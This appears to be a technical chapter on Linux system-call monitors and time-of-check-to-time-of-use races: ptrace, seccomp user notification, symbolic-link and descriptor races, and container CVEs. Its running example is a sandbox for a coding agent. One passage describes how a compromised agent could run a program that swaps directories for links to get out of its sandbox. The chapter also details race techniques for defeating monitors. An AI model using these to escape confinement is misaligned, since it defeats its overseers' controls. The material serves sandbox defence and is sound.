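Programs on LSM hooks also receive data that the kernel has already copied, and this protection need not make a tool slower. In a test by Houssel and colleagues that created 50,000 files, an LSM program increased processor time by 7.27%, while programs attached to the start of system calls increased it by 8.12% to 9.10%. The latter also needed a second program at the end of the call to find out whether the kernel had allowed the operation. The LSM program did not, because the researchers placed it after all the other security modules, so it ran only for operations they had allowed.

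Sources disagree about whether Linux's built-in audit system has the race. Houssel and colleagues say that every approach to tracing system calls has it, and they describe tools based on auditd, the program that collects the audit system's records, as lacking robustness. But Dileo (2021), in *Some Musings on Common (eBPF) Linux Tracing Bugs*, explains that the audit code is inside the kernel functions that process the arguments, and that it logs the values after the kernel has copied them. For `execve`, Dileo traced the order of the kernel's steps and found that the audit code runs after the kernel has set up the arguments in the new program's memory. His evidence is more specific and suggests that the audit system's `execve` records do not have the race.

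## Races on file names, working directories and descriptors

Janus's buffer in kernel memory ensures that the monitor and the kernel read the same path string. It does not prevent what Watson calls semantic races, in which the file that the string refers to changes between the monitor's check and the kernel's open.

Lecture notes from MIT list what the meaning of an argument depends on. The last column below adds how another thread or process can change it:

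| Argument | What its meaning depends on | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| `x` | the current working directory | a thread switches to another directory, or a process moves the directory |
| `a/b/c` | what `a`, `a/b` and `a/b/c` are | a process renames a directory or replaces it with a link |
| descriptor 5 | entry 5 in the process's table of open files | a thread closes the descriptor and reuses its number |

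### A symbolic link replaced after the check

In an example from Garfinkel, Janus lets a program write to `/tmp/foo` and `/tmp/bar` but only read `/tmp/baz`. At the start, `/tmp/foo` is a symbolic link to `/tmp/bar`.

| Step | Event | `/tmp/foo` leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process A asks to open `/tmp/foo` for reading and writing | `/tmp/bar` |
| 2 | Janus checks both `/tmp/foo` and `/tmp/bar` and approves the call | `/tmp/bar` |
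| 3 | Process B deletes the link and creates a new one with the same name | `/tmp/baz` |
| 4 | The kernel opens the file for process A | `/tmp/baz` |

Process A can now write to `/tmp/baz`, even though Janus checked the link's target in step 2. The attack works as long as the change takes effect between that check and the kernel's lookup, so process B does not have to wait for the approval before making its own calls.

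The two processes do not need to share memory, so banning threads would not prevent this race. Process B only needs permission to change the directory that contains the link. Any process that Ana's agent has left running has that permission inside `/work/project`.

### A directory moved under a relative path

A race can also change the meaning of `..`. Suppose Janus allows access only to files in `/tmp`, and process A's current working directory is `/tmp/foo/bar`:

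1. Process A asks to open `../../etc/shadow`.
2. Janus goes up two levels from `/tmp/foo/bar`, arrives at `/tmp/etc/shadow` and approves the call.
3. Process B renames `/tmp/foo/bar` to `/tmp/bar`.
4. The kernel goes up two levels from the same directory, which is now `/tmp/bar`, and opens `/etc/shadow`.

This race doesn't require a symbolic link, and process B changes nothing outside `/tmp`. Ana's policy permits the same kind of move. If a process's working directory is `/work/project/src/lib`, the path `../../out.txt` leads to `/work/project/out.txt`. If another process moves `lib` into `/work/project`, the same path then leads to `/work/out.txt`, outside the project.

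Garfinkel wrote in 2003 that researchers had studied relative-path races much less thoroughly than symbolic-link races, although other kinds of software seemed vulnerable to them too.

### Working directories and descriptors that threads share

Threads can redirect a relative path without changing anything on disk, because they usually share a current working directory:

1. Thread A, working in `/tmp`, asks to open `shadow`.
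2. Janus approves access to `/tmp/shadow`.
3. Thread B switches to `/etc`, which Janus also permits.
4. The kernel opens `/etc/shadow` for thread A.

The threads share a root directory as well, so if the policy allows `chroot`, a thread can redirect absolute paths in the same way.

In Garfinkel's example of a descriptor race, Janus allows a web server to listen on port 80 with a TCP socket but not with a UDP socket. Thread A has a UDP socket with descriptor 6 and a TCP socket with descriptor 7.

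1. Thread A asks to bind descriptor 7 to port 80.
2. Janus finds that descriptor 7 is a TCP socket and approves the call.
3. Thread B closes descriptor 7 and calls `dup2(6, 7)`, which makes 7 a second number for the UDP socket.
4. The kernel binds the UDP socket to port 80.

The register holds the number 7 throughout, so copying the registers on entry gives no protection. This race also affects path lookups, because `openat` can take a descriptor as its starting directory. If thread B makes that descriptor number refer to another directory after the check, the kernel starts the lookup in the new directory.

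Garfinkel suggested that a kernel module could let the monitor lock a thread's working directory and descriptors while it decides whether to allow a system call. He thought this might be safe because that state belongs to one process, unlike the file system, which every process on the machine shares. He did not know how much the locking would reduce performance.

### Why resolving the path first does not help

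Many tools tried to prevent symbolic-link races by converting the path to its canonical form (an absolute path without symbolic links, `.` or `..`) and checking the result against the policy. Some also replaced the program's argument with the canonical path so that the kernel would use the same path.

A canonical path may stop being free of links after the monitor computes it. In Garfinkel's example, the canonical form of `/tmp/foo` is `/tmp/bar`, but process B can replace `/tmp/bar` with a link to `/tmp/baz` before the kernel opens it. If process B has enough permissions, it can also replace `/tmp` with a link to `/etc`.

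Resolving a path name correctly is also hard. If the last component is a link, the monitor has to know whether the call will follow it. The monitor and the target may have different root directories. `/proc/self` refers to whichever process accesses it, so a monitor that resolves `/proc/self/cwd` gets its own working directory instead of the target's. The Janus developers overlooked some of these details when they wrote their own path resolution code. They later had the kernel module call the kernel's own function on behalf of the target, which removed several hundred lines from the policy program. This gave the correct result at the time of the check, but the race remained.

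Checking a path several times to make sure that nothing has changed does not stop an attacker who wins every race, as Dean and Hu (2004) proved in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. They studied privileged programs that call `access` to check whether the user may read a file and then call `open`. The attacker puts a permitted file at the path just before each check and a forbidden file there just after it. Every check then finds the permitted file, and all the other calls find the same forbidden one, so the program detects no inconsistency. The proof covers any design that checks a name and obtains the file in separate steps, including a monitor that resolves Ana's path three times before it lets the kernel open it.

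*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) applies the point to coding agents. Even if a sandbox resolves a path correctly, anything that can modify the directories can replace one of them with a link before the file is opened. A compromised agent can arrange this by asking the sandbox to run a program that keeps making such changes.

### Three restrictions that failed

The Janus developers also considered denying the calls that make these races possible. Garfinkel describes three attempts, each of which left a gap.

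In the first, the program could create symbolic links only to files it was already allowed to access, so it would gain nothing if a race led to one of them. But dangerous links might already exist, or a process outside the sandbox might create one, and the program could move such a link into place by renaming it.

The developers then considered denying both the creation and the renaming of symbolic links, but the program could still rename directories. Suppose a directory contains a link called `foo` that points to the relative path `../quux/baz`. The program renames `/tmp` to `/quux` and moves the directory with the link to `/tmp`. Now `/tmp/foo` leads to `/quux/baz`, the protected file that used to be `/tmp/baz`. Checking every link when the sandbox starts does not prevent this, because the link becomes dangerous only after the renaming.

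The last attempt was to refuse all access through symbolic links. Janus would check whether the path was a link and add the flag `O_NOFOLLOW` to the call in case one appeared after the check. This flag makes `open` fail if the last component of the path is a link, but not if an earlier one is. If `/tmp` becomes a link, the kernel still follows it on the way to `/tmp/foo`. The flag is therefore enough only for single-component paths. Linux has since added an option to `openat2` that refuses links anywhere in the path.

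Garfinkel concluded that a sandbox could not solve the problem in general just by choosing which calls and arguments to allow. Some of these restrictions would also be impractical for Ana, because package managers such as npm routinely create symbolic links and build tools often rename directories.

### A monitor's own copy of kernel state

Janus once had a flaw involving the same two sockets, and exploiting it did not require a second thread. To decide whether a program could bind a socket, Janus looked up the protocol it had recorded when the program created the socket. But the developers had forgotten that `dup2` can change what a descriptor refers to.

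| Call | Descriptor 7 in the kernel | Descriptor 7 in Janus's record |
|---|---|---|
| `socket` creates a UDP socket, descriptor 6 | not in use | no entry |
| `socket` creates a TCP socket, descriptor 7 | TCP | TCP |
| `close(7)` | not in use | TCP |
| `dup2(6, 7)` | UDP | TCP |
| `bind` descriptor 7 to port 80 | UDP | TCP, so Janus allows the call |

The program can make these calls one after another, at any speed, because Janus's record stays wrong once the program closes the TCP socket.

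Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and several other people read it, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later. The developers could have handled `dup2` and the other calls that duplicate descriptors, such as `dup` and `fcntl`. Instead, they chose to get the socket's protocol from the kernel, which already stored it. Garfinkel recommends that monitors avoid keeping copies of kernel state and base their decisions on as little state as possible.

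A monitor can make the same mistake with working directories. If it records each `chdir` call, it also has to handle `fchdir`, which takes a descriptor, and detect when another process moves the directory.

Asking the kernel corrects the monitor's record but does not remove the race between threads, because thread B can still call `dup2` after the kernel answers the monitor and before it binds the socket.

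### Path races in container software

Programs that set up containers face the same problem as a monitor because they check a path and then ask the kernel to act on it. runc, for example, attaches directories to the new container's file system with `mount`, which traditionally takes path names. Sarai (2021), in *CVE-2021-30465*, announced that runc checked the mount target, but another container that shared the volume could replace the target with a symbolic link before the mount.

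Sarai explains that the misplaced mount was not useful by itself, because it appeared only inside the new container's view of the file system. But if the container's configuration contained further mounts that depended on it, an attacker could access the host's whole file system. AppArmor, SELinux and user namespaces could limit the damage but did not block the attack. Version 1.0.0-rc95 fixed the flaw.

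Naeem and Henry used this race as a main test case for Chronos. An ordinary test can miss a race simply because the attacker's change comes too early or too late. Chronos fixes the order of events:

1. runc checks the path and calls `mount`.
2. A seccomp filter returns `USER_NOTIF`, so the kernel suspends the call before looking up the path.
3. A separate process replaces the directory with a link. This process has only the permissions that a real attacker would have.
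4. Once the change is complete, Chronos lets the original call continue.
5. The kernel looks up the path, and Chronos examines where the mount went.

If the mount went to the substituted directory, Chronos labels the version vulnerable. It labels the version fixed only with positive evidence, such as the mount going to the original directory even though the path had changed. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the result is indeterminate.

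The natural window between runc's last check and the kernel's lookup had a median of at most 27.9 microseconds over 1,000 runs. Without the hold, the attack still succeeded in 603 of 2,000 runs. runc refused the mount in 685 of the others, and the attack missed the window in 712. With the hold, the attack succeeded in all 100 runs on the vulnerable version, and the mount went to the right directory in all 50 runs on the fixed version.

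Requiring positive evidence made a difference. Naeem and Henry also tried two simpler checkers that looked only at the call's outcome. In 800 trials in which the change came too late, both labelled the vulnerable version as fixed.

Chronos covers 23 known races in all. These are the results for some of the vulnerable versions:

| Program and flaw | What the attacker changes before the call | Successful ordinary runs | Successful held runs |
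|---|---|---|---|
| runc, CVE-2021-30465 | the directory on which runc mounts a volume | 603 of 2,000 | 100 of 100 |
| runc, CVE-2025-31133 | `/dev/null`, which runc uses to cover a sensitive file | 8 of 200 | 20 of 20 |
| NVIDIA container hook, CVE-2025-23359 | a library that the hook mounts in the container | 31 of 200 | 10 of 10 |
| Docker, CVE-2018-15664 | a path that `docker cp` is about to open | 44 of 200 | 10 of 10 |
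| kubelet (part of Kubernetes), CVE-2021-25741 | part of the path of a mounted volume | 25 of 200 | 10 of 10 |
| rsync, CVE-2026-43619 | part of a path on which rsync acts | 0 of 200 | 10 of 10 |

The runs in which the call was suspended show that a version is vulnerable, but they do not measure how often an attacker would succeed, because a real attacker cannot suspend the call. Success rates in ordinary runs depend heavily on the set-up. For CVE-2021-30465, they ranged from 8% to 94% across different machines and numbers of containers.

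Chronos tests only races that someone has already described, and it excludes syntactic races. It normally suspends a call before the kernel starts the lookup, so testing a change between two steps of the same lookup requires suspending the call inside the kernel.

### Fixes that left a name behind

Naeem and Henry also looked for places where fixed programs still used a path name. Each of the 22 fixes they tested stopped the attack it was written to stop. They tried variants of the attacks on 14 of the fixes, and two of those fixes failed, one in rpm and one in chrony.

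rpm installs software packages on many Linux systems. In CVE-2021-35938, a user who owns a directory can make rpm change the permissions of a different file from the one it means to change. Version 4.18.0 largely fixed this by working with descriptors instead of names. But if an upgrade left a file's content unchanged, rpm still set its permissions by name. In the held test, rpm gave every user write access to a substituted file that only the administrator should have been able to change. Version 4.18.1 corrected this.

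Ordinary tests could hardly have distinguished the incomplete fix from the original flaw, because the attack succeeded in 23 of 100 runs on version 4.17.1 and in 17 of 100 on 4.18.0. Debian 12's package was also vulnerable in all three held runs, although the Debian security tracker listed it as fixed. Debian amended the entry in November 2026.

chrony keeps a computer's clock accurate. Its command-line tool, `chronyc`, creates a socket file and then changes the file's permissions so that the background service can reply. Lichvar (2025), in *client*, a patch from July 2025, describes the race between these two steps. An attacker who already controls the service might replace the socket with a symbolic link, and `chronyc`, running as the administrator, would then change the permissions of another file.

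The patch was meant to reduce this risk, and the release notes for chrony 4.8 described the socket as hidden. In the held tests, versions 4.8 and 4.9 were each still vulnerable in all ten runs, although the attack succeeded only once in 1,200 ordinary runs. Confining `chronyc` with seccomp or SELinux can block it. Chrony's maintainers proposed a further fix that passed all ten held tests, but no release included it as of November 2026.

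The fix for CVE-2021-30465 in runc brought back an older flaw, CVE-2019-19921, by removing the protection against it. In that flaw, a container image supplies `/proc` as a symbolic link. runc remained exposed for 22 months, until version 1.1.5. Exploiting the reintroduced flaw, CVE-2023-27561, did not require a race, because the link was already in the image when runc checked it.

### How many tries a race takes

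An attacker who misses the window can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This table applies the formula to measured rates. The two results from Dean and Hu are for the race between `access` and `open`, without any repeated checks:

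| Race | Measured successes | Chance of success within ten tries | Tries needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc, CVE-2021-30465 | 603 of 2,000 | 97% | 2 |
| `access` and `open`, two processors | 117,573 of 1,000,000 | 71% | 6 |
| runc, CVE-2025-31133 | 8 of 200 | 34% | 17 |
| chrony 4.9 | 1 of 1,200 | 0.8% | about 830 |
| `access` and `open`, one processor, Linux | 1 of 1,500,000 | 0.0007% | about 1 million |

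*p* is about 0.30 for the first race and about 6.7 in ten million for the last, although the second figure is only a rough estimate because it comes from a single success. Dean and Hu's 500 MHz Linux machine made a million attempts in about 22 hours, so an attacker would still have even odds of winning the last race after roughly a day. The higher rates are more relevant to Ana because her computer has several processors.

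The formula also gives the chance that a test will miss a flaw. With the 17% rate for rpm 4.18.0, ten ordinary runs would all fail about 16% of the time, and a tester might conclude that the fix worked. With chrony's rate, even 100 runs would all fail about 92% of the time.

The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every try and that the tries are independent, but neither is quite true. Naeem and Henry repeated the same attack on runc in five batches of 200 runs and got success rates from 15% to 21%. Larger differences between machines can make the formula misleading. Suppose *p* is 0.6 on half of all machines and 0 on the rest. The average is 0.30, which the formula turns into a 97% chance of at least one success in ten tries, but ten tries would produce a success on only about half of the machines.

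Attackers can also raise *p* by learning from earlier tries. Dean and Hu proposed a defence that repeated the check and the opening seven more times, so that an attacker would have to win 15 races in a row. From the rates they had measured, they estimated the chance of success at below one in 10^15, but they admitted that this assumed the races were independent, which was "obviously not realistic". A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues defeated the defence in more than 90% of trials on every system they tested (*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, 2005).

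The length of the window does not predict *p* well. Wei and Pu (2005), in *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, attacked an earlier version of rpm on a single-processor machine. The window was only about 4% of rpm's running time, but on average 85 of 100 attacks succeeded. rpm started new processes during the window, which gave the attacker's process a chance to run. In some runs a change made shortly after the window also worked, because the shell was still reading the altered script. In the text editor `vi`, larger files had longer windows, yet attacks succeeded less often on 2 MB files (4%) than on 500 KB files (8%).

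Some sandboxes ask the user to approve an operation, which makes the window between check and use far longer. Suppose Ana's sandbox shows her the path `/work/project/out/report.txt` and waits for her to approve the write. If the sandbox then opens the file by name, the agent's processes have had several seconds to replace `out` with a link. Commey treats the approval as an ordinary check and argues that it should apply to the file the user approved, not to its name.

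## Monitors in a separate process: ptrace and seccomp user notification

A seccomp filter cannot read a path from a program's memory, but another process can. Linux has two interfaces that let a monitor intercept the system calls of the program it confines, called the target. The older one, `ptrace`, is what debuggers use to control the programs they examine. Seccomp user notification, available since Linux 5.0, lets a filter refer selected calls to a monitor. With either interface, Ana's monitor can distinguish her README from her SSH key. Whether it can enforce that distinction depends on whether the target or the monitor then opens the file.

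### A system call under ptrace

According to the Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)*, a process attached through `ptrace`, the tracer, can stop a thread and read or change its registers and memory. Suppose Ana's monitor is the tracer of the script that opens `/work/project/out/report.txt`:

1. The kernel stops the calling thread just before the system call and notifies the monitor.
2. The monitor reads the thread's registers, which contain the number of `openat` and the address of the path.
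3. The monitor reads the string at that address.
4. The monitor leaves the call as it is, changes its arguments or replaces its number.
5. The monitor restarts the thread, and the kernel copies the path and runs the call.
6. The kernel stops the thread again when the call ends, and the monitor can read or change the result.

The stops in steps 1 and 6 look the same to the monitor, so it has to keep track of which one comes next. If it loses track, it might check a call that the kernel has already run. Linux 5.3 added a `ptrace` request that identifies the kind of stop.

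Each stop pauses only the thread that made the call, so the target's other threads can change the path between steps 3 and 5. This is the race that Watson and Garfinkel described.

A monitor could stop all the other threads until the call ends, but this can make the target hang, because some calls cannot finish until another thread acts. For example, opening a named pipe for reading normally waits until another thread or process opens it for writing, which cannot happen if the writer is one of the stopped threads. The monitor would also have to stop every other process that shares the memory containing the path.

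### One tracer per thread

A thread can have only one tracer. If Ana's monitor traces everything the agent runs, the agent cannot use a debugger such as GDB on a crashing test, because attaching fails with `EPERM`.

The monitor also has to attach to every new thread and process. To make the kernel do this automatically, the monitor must set three options, because the kernel reports a new process as a `fork`, a `vfork` or a `clone` depending on the flags the target used.

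If the monitor exits, the kernel detaches it and lets the target keep running unchecked. Since Linux 3.8, the monitor can set an option that makes the kernel kill the target instead. Ana's monitor needs this option because the agent runs under her user ID and might be able to kill or crash the monitor.

### The cost of each stop

A traced call normally stops twice, and each time the processor switches to the monitor and back. Jain and Sekar, in *User-Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition*, measured this overhead on a 350 MHz Pentium II running Red Hat Linux 5.2. Interception added between 26 and 38 microseconds per call, with most results around 34, or about 12,000 processor cycles. Their monitor did little or nothing with the calls, so almost all of the added time came from the stops.

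The overhead depended on how often a program made system calls. Copying a directory tree took 50% more processor time, but only 5% to 10% more elapsed time, because the program spent much of its time waiting for the disk. For a web server under heavy load, processor time rose by 65% and elapsed time by 35%. The compression program gzip makes few system calls and hardly slowed down.

A seccomp filter can reduce the number of stops. If it returns `TRACE` for `openat` and `ALLOW` for `read` and `write`, the monitor checks each file when the target opens it, and later reads and writes run without a stop.

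### The order of seccomp and ptrace before Linux 4.8

Until Linux 4.7, the kernel ran the seccomp filters before the ordinary entry stop in step 1. This allowed a tracer to change a call after the filter had approved it:

1. The target makes a harmless call, such as `getpid`.
2. The filter allows it.
3. The kernel stops the target, and the tracer replaces the call with one that the filter forbids.
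4. The kernel runs the forbidden call.

Hostile code could exploit this by having one sandboxed process trace another. Developers therefore recommended that filters block `ptrace`. Cook noted that blocking it was a serious limitation for containers in which people wanted to use it.

The changes in Cook (2016), in *[PULL] seccomp update (next)* reversed the order. Since Linux 4.8, the kernel has run the filters after the entry stop, so they check the call as the tracer left it. When the kernel reruns the filters after a `TRACE` stop, it treats another `TRACE` result as `ALLOW`, because otherwise the call would keep returning to the tracer.

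### Resuming a call or performing it

After a monitor approves a path and resumes the thread, the kernel reads the path again, and another thread may have changed it in the meantime. Jain and Sekar tried to make this race hard to exploit. Their monitor could copy an approved argument to a random place in the unused part of the target's stack and change the register to point to the copy. A hostile thread would then have to find the copy before it could change it. They estimated that searching 1 MB would take millions of instructions, while the window for the attack would last only several hundred.

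The window estimate was probably too low. The window includes the switch from the monitor back to the target, and Jain and Sekar themselves wrote that a context switch typically takes as long as thousands of instructions. Watson later measured windows of more than 100,000 cycles in Systrace, which also used a separate process. Jain and Sekar did not claim to have removed the race, and they warned that a successful attack could go undetected.

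Alternatively, the monitor can suppress the call and perform the operation itself. On x86, the `ptrace` mode `PTRACE_SYSEMU` stops the thread at each system call and prevents the kernel from running the call. User Mode Linux, which runs a Linux kernel as an ordinary program, uses this mode to handle all its programs' system calls.

Jain and Sekar had no such mode on Linux. To block a call, their monitor replaced an argument with an invalid one, such as a null pointer instead of a path, and then set the call's result at the exit stop. `fork` takes no arguments, so the monitor let it run and killed the new process before it completed its first system call.

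A `ptrace` monitor can easily perform `mkdir` for the target, because the target needs only the return value. Opening a file is harder, because the monitor gets the descriptor in its own table of open files and `ptrace` has no operation for copying it into the target's table. The monitor would have to make the target run further system calls to receive the descriptor.

### Interception inside the target's own process

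Some tools avoid the overhead of switching processes by running the interception code, or interposer, inside the target. Linux supports this through Syscall User Dispatch, which sends a thread a signal when it attempts a system call so that the signal handler can examine the call. A byte in the process's memory, the selector, turns interception on and off.

Signals are slow too, so newer tools rewrite the program's code. On x86-64, the system-call instruction is two bytes long, the same length as an instruction that calls the function whose address is in `rax`. The tools replace the first instruction with the second. When the program makes a system call, `rax` contains the system-call number, which is normally below 500, so the new instruction calls that low address. The tools fill the lowest memory addresses with code that leads to the interposer.

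lazypoline, from Jacobs, Gülmez and colleagues (2024), in *System Call Interposition Without Compromise*, uses Syscall User Dispatch to catch each system-call instruction the first time it runs and then rewrites it. K23, from Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025), in *Clair Obscur*, rewrites only instructions that it observed during earlier test runs. It uses `ptrace` while the program starts and Syscall User Dispatch for any instructions it missed.

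Gómez Moreno and colleagues compared the tools on eleven server and database workloads. K23 kept about 98% of the original performance, and Syscall User Dispatch alone kept 57%.

These tools are useful for debugging and compatibility, but they do not confine hostile code by themselves, because it can write to the memory they depend on. It could turn off interception by changing the selector, for instance. Jacobs and colleagues state that lazypoline gives no security guarantees against an attacker who targets the interposer. K23 closes several other gaps in lazypoline. For example, an environment variable loads lazypoline's interposer, so a program could escape by starting another program with an empty environment. But Gómez Moreno and colleagues assume that a separate mechanism protects the interposer's memory and exclude attacks on that memory from their threat model.

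Processors offer such a mechanism, called protection keys, which can make parts of a process's memory inaccessible to the rest of its code. A program may still get around the keys by asking the kernel to access the memory for it, so the sandbox also has to control calls such as `open` and `mmap`. Even then, the interposer has to copy a path into protected memory and make the call from that copy. If it checks the path and then makes the original call, it has the same race as a monitor in a separate process.

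### Setting up user notification

With user notification, the kernel passes calls to the monitor, and the target does not need a tracer. The Linux *seccomp_unotify(2)* man page gives container managers as an example. A program in a container may try to mount a file system without the necessary privileges. A manager outside the container can examine the request and perform the mount for it.

Ana's launcher could set up the mechanism like this:

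1. It starts a child process, which will become the agent.
2. The child installs a filter that returns `USER_NOTIF` for `openat` and the other calls that Ana wants to check. It sets a flag that makes the kernel return a new file descriptor, the listener.
3. The monitor gets a copy of the listener, and the child closes its own.
4. The child starts the agent with `execve`.

In step 3, the child can send the listener over a local socket, or the monitor can copy it from the child with `pidfd_getfd`, which requires the same permission as attaching with `ptrace`. The child must not leave the listener open for the agent, because any process that has it can answer notifications.

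Step 3 can be awkward if the filter intercepts the calls that the child needs to send the listener. While reviewing a draft of the manual in 2020, Cook suggested filters that take effect only at the next `execve`. The launcher could then install the filter and keep the listener before starting the child, so the child would not have to send it.

According to the manual, a thread can have only one filter with a listener. If Ana runs her agent in a container whose manager already uses notifications, her launcher cannot add another listener. Cook liked this limit in 2020, when only container managers used the feature, but expected it would eventually have to change. The limit was still in the manual in 2025.

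### From notification to reply

When the script calls `openat`, the filter returns `USER_NOTIF` and the kernel suspends the calling thread before running the call. The monitor then reads a notification from the listener. The notification contains an identifier that is unique for that filter, the ID of the suspended thread, and the same 64 bytes of `seccomp_data` that the filter received, which include the path's address but not the path itself.

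To read the path safely, it follows these steps:

1. It opens `/proc/<thread ID>/mem`, a file that gives access to the target's memory.
2. It asks the kernel whether the identifier is still valid.
3. It copies the string from the address in the notification.
4. It asks again whether the identifier is valid.
5. It decides what to do and sends a reply that includes the identifier.

The check in step 2 guards against opening the wrong process's memory. The target may have exited after the notification, and Linux may have given its thread ID to an unrelated process. If the notification's identifier is still valid after the monitor has opened the memory file, the file belongs to the target.

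The check in step 4 is necessary because a signal can interrupt the suspended call. The manual describes a target that calls `mount`:

1. The monitor opens the target's memory and confirms that the identifier is valid.
2. A signal interrupts `mount`, and the target runs its signal handler.
3. The function that called `mount` returns, and the target reuses the memory that held the path.
4. The monitor reads whatever is there now and treats it as a path.

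Without another check, the monitor might mount something at a location the target never requested. The identifier becomes invalid when the signal interrupts the call, so checking it after step 4 would reveal the mistake.

Cook asked for the manual to make clear that if the check finds the identifier valid, the target is both alive and still waiting in the same call. Because the kernel does not reuse identifiers, one that is still valid after the read shows that the thread was waiting in that call throughout the read, so the monitor copied the bytes from the right address.

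Another thread can overwrite the path before, during or after the read without affecting the identifier, so the check cannot detect whether those bytes have changed. The example program in the manual therefore treats the string as untrusted input. For instance, it rejects a string without a terminating zero byte even if both checks succeed.

### Possible replies

| Reply | What the kernel does | Does the kernel read the target's path? |
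|---|---|---|
| Result or error | returns the monitor's value to the target without running the call | no |
| Injected descriptor | copies one of the monitor's open files into the target's descriptor table, and the target receives its new number | no |
| Continue | runs the target's original call | yes |

The feature originally supported only results and errors. The continue reply arrived in Linux 5.5 and descriptor injection in 5.9.

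A monitor can refuse a call without a race by returning an error, because the kernel then never runs the call. If the monitor replies with continue, the kernel reads the path from the target's memory itself, after the monitor has read it. If a second thread has replaced the README's path with the SSH key's in the meantime, the kernel opens the key.

Injection works for calls that return a descriptor, such as `openat` and `socket`. The monitor opens the file itself, and the kernel gives the target a descriptor for the same open file. Security modules can check the transfer, as they can when one process sends another a descriptor over a socket.

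At first, the monitor had to inject the descriptor and send the reply in separate steps. If a signal interrupted the target's system call between the two steps, the target was left with an open descriptor whose number it had never received. Linux 5.14 added a single operation that does both.

### The manual's mkdir example

The manual includes a small program that uses two of these replies. Its filter notifies the monitor about `mkdir`, which creates a directory, and allows every other call. The monitor reads the path and acts according to how it begins:

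| Path | What the monitor does | What the target receives |
|---|---|---|
| `/tmp/x` | creates the directory | success, with the value 6 |
| `/tmp/nosuchdir/b` | tries to create the directory but fails, because its parent does not exist | "no such file or directory" |
| `./sub` | replies with continue | success, with the value 0 from the kernel |
| `/xxx` | refuses | "operation not supported" |
| `/bye` | refuses, then exits | "operation not supported" |

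The value 6 is the length of the string `/tmp/x`. A real `mkdir` call returns 0 when it succeeds, so this result came from the monitor, not the kernel.

After `/bye`, any further `mkdir` fails with `ENOSYS`. The Linux kernel documentation's *seccomp filter* page gives the same rule for any `USER_NOTIF` call without a listener. For Ana, this is safer than `ptrace`'s default. If her monitor crashes, the agent can no longer open files, whereas a traced agent would keep running unchecked unless the monitor had set the option to kill it when the monitor exits.

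The example demonstrates the interface and is not meant to protect files. If Ana used its rules as a policy, `/tmp/../home/ana/new` would pass the test for `/tmp/`, and the monitor itself would create a directory in her home directory. A program could also avoid the monitor by calling `mkdirat`, which the filter does not intercept. For `./sub`, a second thread could change the path after the monitor had read it.

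### The warning about security policies

According to the manual, user notification "can not be used to implement a security policy!" The main reason given there is the race after a continue reply.

The manual also warns that the target can bypass the monitor by installing another filter whose action takes precedence over `USER_NOTIF`. This seems less serious for Ana's rules, because the actions with higher precedence all block the call, so the target cannot use them to open a forbidden file. But it can use them to hide its attempts from a monitor that keeps a log, or to make a call appear to succeed when it never ran.

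The warning covers some cases that the race does not affect. If a monitor performs the operation itself using its own copy of the path, the kernel does not read the target's copy, so the race after a continue reply cannot occur. Decisions based on register arguments also avoid this race. For example, if Ana wants to approve each new internet socket, her monitor can prompt her and then reply with continue, and the kernel will create the kind of socket she approved. Unlike a filter, the monitor can also keep a record of earlier calls, so it could limit the agent to 50 new processes.

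### When continuing is safe

For a call with a pointer argument, the manual permits a continue reply only if the kernel or another security mechanism would block the call if the argument were changed to something harmful. Its example is again a container manager that handles `mount`. A process in the container may mount a temporary in-memory file system but lacks the privileges to mount a disk. The manager replies with continue to requests for temporary file systems and performs approved disk mounts itself.

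Suppose the process asks to mount a temporary file system, and a second thread changes the request to a disk after the manager has read it. When the manager lets the call continue, the kernel checks the call against the process's own privileges and refuses it. The process gains nothing from the race, because it would get the same error if the manager let every `mount` call continue.

A useful test is to assume that the target will replace the path with the most harmful one possible. Ana's monitor fails when it allows the agent to open the README, because the kernel would also let the agent open her SSH key. If she also used Landlock, a Linux security module, to deny access to `/home/ana/.ssh`, the continue reply would be safe for that rule because Landlock would enforce it. The monitor could at most add a log or a prompt.

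### Opening the file for the target

If Ana's monitor has to enforce the rule by itself, it can use delegation, in which a trusted process performs the operation and returns the result. Garfinkel and colleagues had built Ostia, an earlier sandbox, around the same idea. For `/work/project/out/report.txt`, the steps are:

1. The monitor copies the path into its own memory and checks the identifier.
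2. It checks its copy of the path against the policy.
3. It opens the file using that copy.
4. It injects the descriptor into the target and replies in the same operation.

Neither the monitor nor the kernel reads the target's string again after step 1, so overwriting it afterwards does not change which file the monitor opens. This is true however slow the monitor is and however many threads the target has.

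Delegation alone does not prevent a symbolic-link race between steps 2 and 3, so the monitor has to check the file it actually opens.

Delegation also helps with descriptors. When the target calls `connect`, the notification contains the socket's descriptor number, which is valid only in the target's descriptor table. The monitor can duplicate the descriptor with `pidfd_getfd`, read the address once, and use the duplicate to connect to that address. This connects the target's socket because both descriptors refer to it. If another thread makes the number refer to a different socket in the meantime, the monitor still acts on the socket it checked.

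The monitor has to do this work for every call it intercepts. Jia and colleagues measured about 15,000 cycles for a notification, or about 5 microseconds on a 3 GHz processor. A build that opened 100,000 files would spend about half a second on notifications alone, plus the time the monitor took to read the paths and open the files. Reads and writes would run at full speed, because the filter can allow them without a notification.

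### How a delegated call differs from the original

The monitor is a different process from the target, so the same call can have a different effect:

| | Original call | Call made by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| User ID and privileges | the target's | the monitor's |
| Default restrictions on a new file's permissions | the target's | the monitor's |
| Start of a relative path | the target's working directory | the monitor's working directory |
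| Visible file systems | the target's mount namespace | the monitor's mount namespace |
| Meaning of `/proc/self` | the target | the monitor |

Ana's monitor and agent both run under her user ID, so new files have the right owner. When a monitor opens a file for its target, the kernel checks the monitor's permissions. A monitor with administrator rights may therefore open a file that the target could not, unless it first gives up those rights or checks the target's permissions itself.

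A mount namespace determines which file systems a process can see and where they appear. If the agent runs in a container, `/work/project` inside it may be a different directory from `/work/project` outside. The monitor can reach the target's root directory through `/proc/<thread ID>/root`, but if a path under that directory contains a symbolic link to an absolute path, the kernel normally follows the link from the monitor's own root.

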